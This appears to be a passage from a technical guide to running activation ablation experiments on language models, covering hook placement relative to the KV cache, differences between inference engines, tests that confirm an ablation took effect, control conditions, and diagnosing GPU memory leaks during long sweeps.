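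PyTorch hooks generally run during later generation steps as well as prompt processing, unless something bypasses them. Ferrara also writes that, in a model that reuses cached states, hooks change only prompt processing, but this describes a hook whose code skips the later steps. The study's longer condition therefore seems to involve a second intervention on the question's tokens rather than intervention throughout the answer.

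The difference matters because each choice of duration tests a different claim:

| Hook active during | Prompt entries in the cache | Computation at new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | Edited | Intact layers attend to edited entries |
| Decode only | Original | Edited |
| Both | Edited | Edited |

With a prefill-only projection, intact layers can write the removed direction back into the residual stream at each new token, so a weak effect would not show that the direction is unimportant. With a decode-only projection, the model processes the user's objection normally, so the reply must start with the same token as the baseline. If that token begins "You're right", the rest of the reply may concede anyway. The running example should apply the projection in both phases, because its question is whether the behaviour depends on the component at any point.

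### Repetition loops in the capitulation study

Two engines can also generate different text for reasons unrelated to the ablation. In their study of capitulation, Aamir and Bin Adil used a fast batched engine for the behavioural measurements and TransformerLens for the ablations. With greedy decoding in float32, TransformerLens produced repetition loops in 13% of Llama-3.1-8B episodes, according to a test for repeated five-item sequences. The batched engine produced them in fewer than 1% with the same weights.

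Aamir and Bin Adil do not identify the cause of the loops. The ablation can't explain them, because 94 replies were affected in each arm and the baseline arm had no ablation hooks. Rounding is also unlikely to be the cause, because both engines used float32, in which greedy replies usually agree across set-ups, and rounding differences would not obviously favour loops. A difference in how the engines implement the model or prepare its input seems more likely. For example, TransformerLens may have added a second start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one, or failed to recognise some of the markers that can end a Llama reply. Both possibilities would be easy to check.

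They report that Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected on the same code path. They support this with abandonment rates of 2.0% and 1.5% in the two arms, but this evidence is indirect because a looping reply could still reach an answer.

Because replies looped at equal rates in the two arms, the loops added roughly the same errors to both, and most of their effect cancels in the difference. Loops can still make a real effect look smaller. If looping replies never respond to the ablation, a true change of −4.8 points, the size found in Qwen2.5-7B, would appear as −4.2 in Llama. The interval around the measured change of +1.4 rules out even −4.2. Excluding abandoned answers gave +0.4, with an interval from −3.8 to +4.7. The same questions may not have looped in both arms, but the null result does not depend on how the analysis counts those answers.

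The equal rates do not make the result representative of Llama under normal generation. Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer in 31.9% of exchanges in the batched engine, compared with 21.2% in the TransformerLens baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were much closer, at 18.3% and 17.8%. These rates cover different sets of questions and treat abandoned answers differently, so the engine does not explain the whole gap. Even so, the Llama ablation tested a model that behaved differently from the one in the main behavioural results.

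A frequency penalty discourages loops by lowering a token's logit each time the token appears, but TransformerLens applies it only when sampling. Greedy decoding takes the highest original logit, so setting `freq_penalty` has no effect. Aamir and Bin Adil could have written a greedy decoder that blocks repeated sequences or switched to sampling, but either choice would have meant rerunning both models. A penalty that counts tokens in the prompt could also distort the experiment by making the model less likely to repeat its original answer, which is the behaviour under study.

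### Why both arms need the same engine

Suppose the baseline comes from a batched engine and the ablated replies come from a hooked one. The measured difference has two parts:

ablated(hooked) − baseline(batched) = [ablated(hooked) − baseline(hooked)] + [baseline(hooked) − baseline(batched)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ablation, and the second is the difference between engines. Adding questions does not separate these two effects, as is also the case when the batch size changes.

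In the running example, removing the fitted direction cuts abandonments from 40 to 30, a drop of 5 percentage points. If a batched engine produced 34 abandonments without ablation, using that count as the baseline would shrink the apparent drop to 2 points. If 13% of replies looped in one arm and 1% in the other, and the grader counted half of the looping replies as abandonments, the loops alone would create a false difference of 6 points.

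Aamir and Bin Adil planned to require the two engines to agree before the study began. The check failed, and they replaced it with a stricter rule that every causal comparison must stay within one engine. The rule is sound even when an agreement check passes, because a small remaining difference could matter for an effect of a few points. It still allows a large survey of behaviour to run in a fast engine, as long as each ablation has its own baseline in the hooked one.

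Hooks can slow generation considerably. *vLLM-Lens* describes a plug-in that adds interventions to vLLM, and benchmarks it by generating 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model while extracting activations from one layer. The plug-in was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens and 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, but about 20% slower than plain vLLM. The benchmark ran on the cluster for which the plug-in had been optimised, so the ratios may be smaller elsewhere.

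For the running example, however, the same-engine rule adds little time, because five of the six conditions need hooks anyway. If each condition takes an hour in TransformerLens, moving only the baseline to vLLM would save less than one hour out of six, too little to justify an uninterpretable comparison. To save much more, the team would have to move the ablations to vLLM too.

### Interventions inside fast engines

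*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that standard vLLM does not let users read or change important internal activations, and describes another plug-in that does. The optimisations that make such engines fast also make ordinary hooks difficult to use. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes modifying a rival engine, SGLang, to collect activations at tens of thousands of tokens per second.

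One obstacle is the shape of the tensor. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that these engines mix prompt tokens and new tokens from different requests in one tensor of shape [number of tokens, vector length]. There is no separate batch dimension, so `x[:, 3] = 0` zeroes the fourth entry of every token's vector, including those of unrelated requests, instead of zeroing the fourth token.

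CUDA graphs can also prevent hooks from running. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the engine can replay it without running the Python code again. As with a compiled model, a hook added after recording won't run on replay. *DeltaServe* (2026) notes that engines can often record a whole decode pass, while prefill uses smaller recorded pieces and runs attention outside them. A hook on attention could therefore apply the ablation to the prompt but not the reply, without raising an error.

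*vLLM-Lens* reads the engine's record of where each request begins and applies a steering vector only to the matching slice, so ablated and unmodified requests can share a batch. The plug-in works only on the residual stream. Its package page says that additional hooks require changes to the source code, so zeroing individual heads would too.

Blum and colleagues instead compile interventions into vLLM's own execution path, so that CUDA graphs include them. Users specify the layers, the location within each layer and the computation, and can turn an intervention on for individual requests. The compiler rejects a location that the model does not expose. In their tests, the system had up to two orders of magnitude less overhead than existing frameworks.

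Ablations that change attention weights remain harder. Fast engines usually compute attention with FlashAttention, which never writes the full set of weights to the GPU's main memory. Blum and colleagues built a modified version that exports selected weights for reading, but this does not change the attention output. Zeroing a head's output before W_O is easier because that value still exists as a separate tensor.

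To satisfy the same-engine rule when both arms use vLLM, the baseline should run with the plug-in loaded and the same engine settings as the ablated run. Otherwise the two arms may differ in more than the ablation, because a plug-in may turn off CUDA graphs or change the attention kernel.

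## Tests that an ablation took effect and was removed

Because most hook faults raise no error, a team has to test for them. Five short tests on a handful of prompts detect nearly all the faults described so far. Each test misses some faults, so a sweep needs all five.

### A hook that changes nothing

The no-op test runs the same prompts once without hooks and once with hooks that return every activation unchanged. Both runs must use the same batch layout, because regrouping prompts can change the rounding. The test passes if the two sets of logits match bit for bit. A pass shows that attaching hooks does not alter the computation, for example by switching the attention backend or converting activations to another precision.

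Zhou ran this check before analysing any results from the earthquake model. One intervention in that study multiplied selected activations by a factor s, and the other added a direction with strength α. At s = 1 and α = 0 the hook returned the original tensor object, and the hooked and unhooked logits were bit-identical, so the hooks were harmless when switched off. But returning the original object skips the intervention's arithmetic, so this version can't catch mistakes there. A stricter version keeps the arithmetic and sets only the strength to zero. Computing x − 0 × (x·d)d still gives exactly x, and the test also covers any reshaping or conversion inside the hook.

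A hook that never runs passes both versions.

### Counting the calls

A counter inside each hook shows whether and how often it ran. Aamir and Bin Adil project their direction out at three places in every layer: at the input, between the attention part and the feedforward network, and at the output. A model with 32 layers therefore has 96 hooks. A reply of 150 tokens takes 150 passes, one for prefill and 149 for decode, so a batch of such replies should produce 96 × 150 = 14,400 hook calls.

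The program should check each hook's call count separately, because a missing hook and a duplicate can cancel out in the total. A count of 0 means the hook never attached or the engine bypassed it. A count of 1 suggests it ran only during prefill, and a count of 300 suggests someone registered it twice. Batches often finish before the 150-token limit, so the program should compare each count with the number of passes the batch actually took.

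The counter records only that the hook function ran. A hook that computes the correct output but doesn't return it will still be counted, even though the ablation has no effect.

### Measuring the activation

The third test compares the target activation with its intended value. It has to read the activation outside the ablation hook, for instance in a second hook that runs later on the same module. Printing `x` inside a hook that never returns `x` would show the ablated value even if the rest of the model never received it.

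For a zeroed head, the target entries must be exactly 0 and all other entries must keep their original values. Huang checks both on a small GPT-2 before running the full experiment. For mean ablation, the target entries must equal the stored averages. If those averages are all zero, that suggests a zeroing hook was active while the program computed them.

Rounding leaves a small remainder after a projection. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a component of 20 along d. If the hook calculates in FP32 and stores the result in BF16, rounding changes each entry by at most 0.4%, so the component left along d is at most about 0.4. It is usually much smaller, because errors in thousands of entries mostly cancel. A direction of length 1.1 instead of 1 would leave a component of −4.2, far outside that limit.

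This test can pass even when the ablation is in the wrong place in the model. Huang found existing code that zeroed one head-sized slice of the attention module's output, after W_O had mixed the heads. A reading there would have shown the expected zeros. Yet across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. Huang's tests therefore also check the input to W_O, which the misplaced hook does not change.

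### A hook that must do damage

The destructive test uses the same modules and installation code as the real ablation but replaces the whole activation with zeros or large random numbers. If the logits don't change substantially, the model isn't using the tensor that the hook edits.

Real ablations often have too small an effect to confirm that they were applied. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing one head in the first layer of a small transformer raised the validation loss from 1.706 to 1.712, while zeroing all 16 heads in that layer raised it to 3.963, a change too large to mistake for rounding error.

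The program should compare the logits prompt by prompt, because a hook that reaches only the first prompt in a batch still changes the batch average. It should also compare them during decode, in case the hook acts only on the prompt. Neither comparison can confirm that the hook is in the right place, since Huang's misplaced hook also changed the logits.

### Rerunning the baseline

After removing the hooks, the program reruns the test prompts and compares the logits with those from the first baseline. If they match, nothing left over from the ablation, such as a hook or an edited cache entry, is still affecting those prompts.

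Published checks of the baseline differ in strictness. Huang requires the output to return exactly to its original value. Zhou generated eight separate baselines and got the same predictions on all 65 buildings, but with only three possible grades per building, small changes in the scores could have gone unnoticed. A test that tolerates a small change in the loss could also miss a leftover hook, because some ablations barely change the loss. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed seven of the eight sub-networks active at a token in a mixture-of-experts model. This raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average in every tested layer up to layer 9. Whenever the batch layout is fixed, it is better to require the logits to match exactly.

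Comparing baseline runs from before and after an ablation will not reveal a fault that was already present in the first run, because both runs share it. The first baseline should therefore come from a new process. The comparison will also not reveal an ablation that never took effect, since there was nothing to undo.

| Fault | Tests that detect it |
|---|---|
| Attaching hooks changes the backend or precision | No-op |
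| The name filter matches no module | Call count, activation, destructive |
| The hook doesn't return its new tensor | Activation |
| The hook edits an unused tuple element | Destructive, if it edits the same element |
| A loop variable captured late zeroes the wrong head | Activation |
| The hook reaches only the first prompt in a batch | Activation and destructive, prompt by prompt |
| The hook runs only during prefill | Call count |
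| The hook zeroes a slice after W_O | Activation, read at the input to W_O |
| The hook stays on after its condition | Restoration |

### Why identical text does not prove a failure

Suppose the next token is either "Mars" or "Venus", and "Mars" leads by 0.5 in the logits of the intact model. If there are no other likely candidates, "Mars" has a probability of 62%. An ablation narrows the gap to 0.1, which lowers the probability to 52%, but greedy decoding still returns "Mars". If the top token also stays the same at every other position, the whole reply is identical to the baseline, even though the ablation removed four fifths of the lead at this one.

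On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small ranks the correct word first in 99.5% of the examples and gives it an average log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. A fall of 0.412 in log-probability, the average effect of the five selected heads, would reduce that to 29%, and the word could still rank first. On an arithmetic task that the model never gets right, accuracy is already zero, so an ablation can't lower it.

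A working ablation may also have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. Ferrara notes that this "Hydra effect" can leave the output almost unchanged even after a strong local intervention.

The team should compare logits before it compares text. Both arms have the same input at the first token of the reply, so their logits can be compared directly. At later tokens, the comparison is valid only while the two replies match, unless the program forces both arms to follow the same tokens. *H-Probes* (2026), which projects subspaces out of a model's hidden states, measures both the change in accuracy when the model regenerates its responses and the mean absolute change in logits when the model is forced through the correct answer. To test the hooks, the program should feed in the forced tokens one at a time, using the KV cache, because feeding them in together would run a single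 prefill pass and leave the decode hooks untested.

Logits that match bit for bit are much stronger evidence of a failed hook than matching text, because a Llama 3 model produces about 128,000 logits at each position and a real edit would nearly always change some of them. But a working hook can also leave every logit unchanged, for example when it ablates a sub-network of a mixture-of-experts model that no token in the prompt reaches. Engmann and colleagues avoid this case because they ablate only sub-networks that are active at the token they measure.

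When both arms use greedy decoding in the same engine, differing text is evidence that the ablation took effect. Aamir and Bin Adil's ablation had no detectable effect on Llama-3.1-8B overall, but the two arms' results differed on some questions. Inert hooks would have produced the same replies and a difference of exactly zero on every question. Unless the grader gave different verdicts on identical text, the hooks did change the model, though this doesn't show that they removed the right direction.

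### Five bugs in one set of experiments

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) edited activations to stop small language-model agents from asking needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. They list five bugs in the code that ran and scored their experiments, and explain how they found each one. They judged that two of the bugs would have led to an unsupported conclusion.

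One of those two was a faulty port of the model OLMo-3 that left an attention weight unfilled. The harness fed in different prompts and required the activations at the last position to differ, but they were bit-identical. Every prompt ended with the same formatting token, so the activations there could differ only if attention brought in information from earlier text, and it brought in none. The five hook tests could all have passed on this model, because they check what an edit does to a model and not whether the model itself works.

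The harness also ran the opposite check, using pairs of prompts that shared an instruction and differed only in the list of items in the workspace. Within each pair, the activations at the last token of the instruction had to match exactly, and any difference would have meant a bug.

The other serious bug was that the program did not stop at the end of the agent's turn, so the reply "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" and the scoring code misread it. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison. Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by comparing the unedited model's behaviour during evaluation with its behaviour during data collection. After they fixed it, the rates agreed within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons. That margin is reasonable across different test scenarios, but it is wider than the 5-point effect in the running example.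 Researchers who rerun the same prompts can require an exact match.

The third bug is the most awkward for anyone who relies on automatic checks, because the error that led to its discovery barely changed after the fix. The measurement software preprocessed the model's weights in a way that changed the residual stream values. Zavattari and colleagues were reading those values with a sparse dictionary, a set of learned features, which someone else had trained on the original values. A reconstruction error of 8.65 made them suspicious, and a code audit revealed the mismatch. Fixing it lowered the error only to 8.58. The error was measured relative to the variance between episodes, which was tiny because the paired prompts were nearly identical, so it would have been large even without the bug. They never measured how much the mismatch had affected later results.

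An ablation can go wrong in the same way if a team estimates d from original activations and removes it from preprocessed ones. The component along d falls to zero, so the activation test passes, but d no longer represents the behaviour. Estimating and removing d with the same loaded model avoids this.

The remaining two bugs affected only speed and memory.

### Controls for a working ablation

Once the hooks work, the team still has to show that the effect is specific to the component it chose. Controls such as random directions, random heads and sham interventions test this, but they can't replace the installation tests. If ablating a random direction changes nothing, the ablation might be harmless or its hook might have failed, so the controls have to pass the five tests too.

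The random control should disturb the model about as much as the real ablation does, and using a random direction of the same length as the fitted one does not ensure this. The activation of length 100 has a component of 20 along the fitted direction, but in 4,096 dimensions its component along a random direction is typically about 100/√4096, or 1.6. Projecting out the random direction therefore makes an edit less than a tenth as large, even though both directions have length 1. The random-direction condition in the running example has this weakness. Subtracting 20 units along the random direction instead would match the size of the real edit.

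Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Setting the activation's position along a random direction changed the agent's decision in at most one of 74 cases, but the procedure moved the activation only slightly, and they did not record by how much. This control is therefore stronger evidence against a fault in the editing code than against a general effect of large edits. Another of their controls altered randomly chosen dictionary features that happened to be inactive, and it changed nothing. Zhou used a better-matched control, adding a random direction rescaled to the length of the fear direction. This had no significant effect on how many unsafe buildings the model flagged (p = 0.46).

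Ferrara argues that a random edit of equal size is still too lenient a control. Activations occupy a small part of the available space, and a random direction mostly points away from it, so a random edit does less damage than a real one of the same size. Ferrara therefore scales the random edit until its effect on the model's output matches that of the real one. The study managed this in only one model, overshot in a second and used unit-length directions in the other six.

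The control has to be matched to the real ablation on a general measure of disturbance, because a control matched on the behaviour under study could never differ from the real ablation on that behaviour. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* happens to contain a close match. Zeroing the four selected heads raised the validation loss to 1.823, and zeroing four others from the same layer raised it to 1.802. Accuracy on the task under study was 84.3% without ablation, 15.1% with the selected heads zeroed and 84.7% with the others zeroed. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter specifically for the task.

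A sham intervention goes through the whole procedure without altering anything. Ferrara needed shams because a model that always reports a change would otherwise appear to detect every intervention. In a greedy ablation sweep, a sham should reproduce the baseline replies, so it is a no-op test on the full set of questions. It can also be used to check the grader, because if identical replies get different grades, part of any measured effect is grading noise.

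### An ablation with no memory on either side

The same kind of failure occurs in software without hooks. Son, Han and colleagues (*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, 2026) tested a system of cooperating agents that stores its reasoning on each question and can retrieve it for later ones. Their ablation switched this memory off. They then discovered that nothing had ever read the stored records, so both arms of every earlier memory ablation had run without memory.

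They found three other faults and turned all four faults into conditions for a valid ablation. The last column of the table shows how each condition applies to hooks.

| Condition | What had gone wrong | Counterpart in a hook experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The component ran | Both arms had no working memory | The call count matches the number of passes |
| The runs were independent | All 100 questions in one run already had stored answers from earlier runs | No hook or cache entry survives from another condition |
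| Only the named factor changed | A fix to the code that extracts answers reached one arm only | Both arms use the same engine and settings |
| The effect exceeds the measurement noise | Differences under 6 points looked meaningful when reruns varied by 9 to 10 | The effect exceeds the error across questions and from numerical changes |

The uneven fix made memory appear to add 37 percentage points on one benchmark, but the gain was 1 point when both arms ran the same code. After all the corrections, memory improved accuracy by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +4.6.

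For the first condition, Son and colleagues recommend a counter for every component and a check that it is not zero. That check would miss a hook that ran on only one of 150 passes, so a hook experiment can use a stricter one. Their live test, which is worth copying, sends one query with memory on and one with memory off, and requires the retrieval step to appear only when memory is on. The step's absence when memory is off proves little, because it would also be absent if nobody had configured the store.

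Son and colleagues test the third condition by comparing the requests from the two arms, which must differ in exactly one field. A team can do the same with the saved settings of two hook conditions. The test for the fourth condition transfers less well. They estimate noise from repeated runs, but once they cleared the memory between runs and repaired the server, four repeats were identical. As with any repeats under greedy decoding, an estimate of zero noise does not make every small difference meaningful.

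### The tests in code

In this pseudocode, `run` processes a few test prompts in a fixed batch and then feeds in the first four tokens of the baseline reply one at a time. It returns the logits and the number of passes. `install` is a context manager that attaches the hooks with the sweep's own code, and `reader` measures the activation that the rest of the model receives.

```python
def check(cond):
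    with install(cond, edit="noop") as hooks:
        out = run(tests)
        assert len(hooks) == cond.expected_hooks
        assert all(h.calls == out.passes for h in hooks)
        assert equal(out.logits, ref)

    with install(cond, edit="destroy"):
        assert every_prompt_changes(run(tests).logits, ref)

    with install(cond, edit="real") as hooks, reader(cond) as r:
        out = run(tests)
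        assert all(h.calls == out.passes for h in hooks)
        assert r.error <= cond.tolerance   # distance from intended value
        log(cond, largest_difference(out.logits, ref))

    assert equal(run(tests).logits, ref)   # restoration

# Before the sweep, in a new process
ref = run(tests).logits
assert equal(run(tests).logits, ref)       # the set-up repeats exactly
assert all_different(ref)                  # different prompts, different logits
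for cond in ablations:
    check(cond)

# During the sweep
for cond in conditions:
    assert equal(run(tests).logits, ref)   # nothing left from before
    with install(cond, edit="real") as hooks:
        out = generate(questions)
        assert all(h.calls == out.passes for h in hooks)
assert equal(run(tests).logits, ref)
```

For the baseline condition, the "real" edit is the no-op hook. The restoration test runs at the start of each condition because an exception could skip a test at the end. The program logs how much the real ablation changes the logits but sets no minimum, since a small effect may be a true result. An effect of exactly zero needs an explanation before the sweep begins.

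With five ablations, the tests before the sweep take 22 runs of five passes each. These 110 passes are fewer than the 150 it takes to generate a single batch of full-length replies.

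## What fills GPU memory during a long sweep

A sweep can pass all five hook tests and still lose results because the GPU runs out of memory. The model's weights, the KV cache, the logits and any activations that hooks save take up most of the space. Their sizes depend only on the model's dimensions, the number format and the number of tokens in a batch, so the team can estimate them before the run.

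### A memory budget

For a batch of B sequences, each T tokens long including the reply, the sizes in bytes are:

weights = P × s

KV cache = 2 × L × H × h × B × T × s

saved activations = C × d × B × T × s

logits at every position = V × B × T × s

Here s is the number of bytes per number (4 in float32, 2 in the 16-bit formats), P the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads per layer, h the entries per head, d the length of a residual-stream vector, C the number of places where a hook saves such a vector, and V the vocabulary size. The factor of 2 accounts for both keys and values.

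*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries, and 32 attention heads that share 8 key-value heads for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds the exact vocabulary size of Llama-3.1-8B, 128,256, and the 128 entries per head. The weight matrices implied by these dimensions total 8.03 billion parameters, which matches NVIDIA's figure.

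The table shows the budget in float32 for 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in all. One GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 1.07 GB.

| Item | Size per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | 29.9 GiB |
| KV cache | 256 KiB | 16.0 GiB |
| One saved residual vector per layer | 512 KiB | 32.0 GiB |
| Logits at every position | 501 KiB | 31.3 GiB |
| Sum | | 109.2 GiB |

The sum is far too large for an 80 GB GPU, even without the temporary values each layer needs while it runs. Applying a softmax to all the logits would create a second tensor of 31 GiB.

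Using the 32 attention heads instead of the 8 key-value heads in this estimate would wrongly put the KV cache at 64 GiB. Memory use can also far exceed the estimate if the user saves more activations than intended. TransformerLens' `run_with_cache` saves every activation unless the user passes a filter, and that normally includes the attention weights. Each head has one weight for every pair of positions, so these weights take B × 32 × T² × s bytes per layer. That is 16 GiB for one layer here and 512 GiB for all 32.

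The running example is much smaller. With prompts of about 100 tokens and replies of up to 150, a batch of 32 holds up to about 8,000 tokens. The KV cache takes 2 GiB and the prompt's logits take 1.5 GiB, so the run needs about 34 GiB including the weights. If it runs out of memory halfway through on an 80 GB GPU, something is probably accumulating in memory.

### Why the first conditions succeed

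The simplest cause is a list that keeps growing. Suppose a hook appends the residual stream at ten layers to a Python list for later analysis. Each pass through the 200 questions adds 7.6 GiB, so the baseline's five repeats add 38 GiB and bring the total, including the weights, to 68 GiB. The baseline finishes normally, but the next condition runs out of memory within its first two repeats.

A list of single numbers can use even more memory if gradient tracking is on, because PyTorch attaches to each result a record of how it was computed, including the intermediate values needed to differentiate it. In an example from PyTorch's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the line `total_loss += loss` in a training loop keeps this history for every step, and the fix is to write `total_loss += float(loss)`. A sweep has the same problem if its script stores the difference between two logits as a tensor.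 For a batch of 32 prompts of 100 tokens, the feedforward networks' intermediate values alone take 5.5 GiB, and one stored number keeps them all in memory. Library functions that generate text usually turn gradients off, so the problem arises mostly in direct forward passes, such as those that compare logits.

Caching hooks left on the model can also multiply the number of outputs each run saves. In the forum thread *[PyTorch] How to clear the modules output history when using register_forward_hook?*, a user's hooks stored 10 outputs on the first run and 20 on the second, because the code had added ten more hooks without removing the old ones. If the list had also been kept between runs, it would have held 10, then 30, then 60 entries. Duplicate entries that refer to the same tensor use little extra memory, but a hook that stores a clone uses new memory every time.

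Removing hooks does not delete the values they saved. According to *Hooks*, a guide to the interpretability library Unseal, the library removes its hooks after each forward pass but leaves the saved values in a dictionary, which can fill up memory over many different hooks. Reusing the same dictionary keys overwrites the old values, while adding the condition's name to each key keeps them all.

Python frees a tensor only when nothing refers to it, and some references are easy to overlook. A variable assigned inside a loop still exists after the loop ends. In the line `cache = run(prompts)`, Python finishes the new run before it discards the old `cache`, so both are in memory at once. Two 32 GiB caches plus the weights would not fit on an 80 GB GPU, so the second condition would run out of memory even though the first ran without trouble. Writing `del cache` before the call prevents this.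 Notebooks also keep a reference to the value of any cell that ends in a bare expression.

Exceptions hold references too. As PyTorch explains, an exception object refers to the function call that raised it, which keeps that function's tensors alive. Code inside the `except` block therefore tries to recover while the failed batch still occupies the GPU. The recovery code has to come after the block:

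```python
failed = False
try:
    out = generate(batch)
except torch.OutOfMemoryError:
    failed = True

if failed:
    out = recover(batch)
```

PyTorch's example catches `RuntimeError`, which also covers many unrelated faults, so catching only the out-of-memory error is safer. Keeping exception objects in an error log prevents GPU memory from being freed, so a program should log the error text instead. An interactive session also keeps the latest uncaught traceback, so rerunning a failed notebook cell may run out of memory again even with a smaller batch.

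A later condition may also need more memory than the baseline. Every new token adds 8 MiB to the KV cache for a batch of 32. With the running example's limit of 150 tokens, the cache grows by at most 1.2 GiB. With a limit of 2,000, an ablation that makes replies loop until they reach the limit could add almost 16 GiB, even if the baseline's replies all stopped after 60 tokens. A successful baseline is therefore a poor test of whether the other conditions will fit. Forcing a batch of the longest prompts to generate up to the limit with the hooks installed is a better test.

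### Allocated and reserved memory

PyTorch keeps the memory of freed tensors and reuses it for later ones, rather than returning it to the GPU's driver each time. According to *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022), it does this because the driver's functions for returning memory can make the program wait for the GPU. Allocated memory is what live tensors occupy. Reserved memory is everything PyTorch has obtained from the driver, whether in use or not.

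NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* illustrates the difference between allocated and reserved memory with a 4 GB tensor. Creating the tensor raises both to 4 GB. Deleting it lowers allocated memory to zero but leaves 4 GB reserved. A new 1 GB tensor then uses part of the old block, leaving 3 GB free for other tensors. The monitoring tool `nvidia-smi` would show at least 4 GB in use throughout, so it can't show whether a script has released its tensors.

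PyTorch may be unable to use free reserved memory for a particular request. It reserves memory in segments and divides each segment into blocks. Neighbouring free blocks merge, but blocks in different segments cannot. In *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?*, Yang (2026) creates eight tensors of 16 MiB, frees them all, and then creates four of 32 MiB. Each small tensor had its own segment, so none of the free blocks is large enough, and reserved memory doubles from 128 to 256 MiB. When the 32 MiB tensors are created and freed first, two 16 MiB tensors fit in each segment, and reserved memory stays at 128 MiB.

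Varying batch sizes fragment GPU memory in practice. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017, last updated July 2026) describes a program that runs with batch size N and then N + 1. Some of the slightly larger tensors go into old segments meant for other uses, leaving thin, unusable slices at the end. In a model with more than 50 layers, this can happen more than 50 times. Changes in prompt and reply length have a similar effect during a sweep.

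Setting `PYTORCH_ALLOC_CONF=expandable_segments:True` addresses the problem. (Older guides use `PYTORCH_CUDA_ALLOC_CONF`, which still works.) With this setting, PyTorch reserves one long range of addresses and attaches physical memory to it as needed, by default in pages of 20 MiB for larger tensors. In Yang's example, the eight small tensors take seven pages, or 140 MiB. After they are freed, their blocks merge into one, and the four large tensors fit without new memory. PyTorch still labels the option experimental and leaves it off by default.

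Expandable segments do not help when long-lived tensors sit between short-lived ones. Yang creates four 16 MiB tensors in such a segment and frees the first and third. Counting the unused end of the last page, the segment then has 48 MiB free, but it is split into three separate 16 MiB pieces, so a 32 MiB tensor does not fit. A hook that saves a small activation during every batch could produce this pattern, because the saved tensors remain after the temporary ones around them are freed.

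Many scripts call `torch.cuda.empty_cache()` after each condition. The function returns unused reserved memory to the driver, where other programs can use it, but it cannot free a tensor that is still referenced. According to PyTorch's description of the function, it gives PyTorch itself no extra memory, though it may reduce fragmentation in some cases. Yang's first example is probably such a case, because the eight free segments could go back to the driver, which could then supply segments of 32 MiB. The function cannot return a segment that contains even one live tensor.

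When the driver can't allocate the requested memory, PyTorch automatically empties its cache and tries again before raising an error. Calling `empty_cache()` after an out-of-memory error is therefore unlikely to help unless the program has first dropped its references to the failed batch. PyTorch counts these retries in `num_alloc_retries`, and a rising count is an early warning that the run is near its memory limit.

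### Telling a leak from a peak

A leak is memory that a condition fails to release, and it grows from one condition to the next. A peak is a temporary demand within one condition. To tell them apart, the program should measure memory at the same point in every condition, after it has saved the results and deleted its temporary variables:

```python
for cond in conditions:
    gc.collect()
    torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()
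    log(cond, "start", torch.cuda.memory_allocated())
    try:
        run_and_save(cond)
    finally:
        log(cond, "peak", torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated(),
            "reserved", torch.cuda.memory_reserved())
```

`gc.collect()` removes objects that refer to each other in a loop, which Python might otherwise free only later. These invented series, in GiB, show three sweeps that each fail once on an 80 GB GPU:

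| Sweep | Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Allocated at start | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 | 70 |
| | Peak allocated | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 | Fails |
| Peak | Allocated at start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| | Peak allocated | 40 | 40 | 41 | 40 | Fails | 40 |
| Fragmentation | Allocated at start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| | Peak allocated | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Fails |
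| | Reserved | 46 | 53 | 60 | 68 | 75 | Fails |

With a leak, the starting value rises by a similar amount each time, and the condition that fails is one that happens to run late and would succeed if run alone. With a peak, the starting value stays flat, and the fifth condition would fail in any position. In the fragmented sweep, live tensors never use more than 40 GiB before the failure, but reserved memory keeps climbing. High reserved memory is harmless when whole segments are free, because PyTorch can release them, so the sign of fragmentation is a failure that occurs while reserved memory is far above allocated memory.

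A single small rise in memory use after the first condition is normal. For example, the matrix multiplication library keeps a workspace of about 8 MiB by default after its first use.

When the log shows a leak, a memory snapshot can identify the line of code responsible. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) describes the procedure:

```python
torch.cuda.memory._record_memory_history(max_entries=100_000)
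run_two_conditions()
torch.cuda.memory._dump_snapshot("sweep.pickle")
```

The file opens in a browser-based viewer that draws every live tensor over time. A leaked tensor appears as a band that never ends, and pointing at it shows the code that created it. A second view shows how each segment was divided at any moment, including when an out-of-memory error occurred, so it can confirm fragmentation. Each entry in the history takes several kilobytes, and the number of entries has no practical limit by default, so a long sweep needs `max_entries` to keep the history from filling the computer's main memory.

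Snapshots cover only memory that PyTorch manages. If `torch.cuda.device_memory_used()` reports much more than PyTorch has reserved, another library or another program is using the GPU. The PyTorch documentation suggests looking for Python subprocesses that are still running after the main program has quit.

### What each remedy changes

The sizes in this table refer to the 109 GiB budget above:

| Remedy | Effect on memory | Cost |
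|---|---|---|
| Save one layer instead of 32 | Saved activations fall from 32 to 1 GiB | Other layers need a new run |
| Save only the last position, at all 32 layers | Saved activations fall from 32 GiB to 16 MiB | Earlier positions need a new run |
| Compute logits only at the last position | Logits fall from 31.3 GiB to 16 MiB | No scores for earlier tokens |
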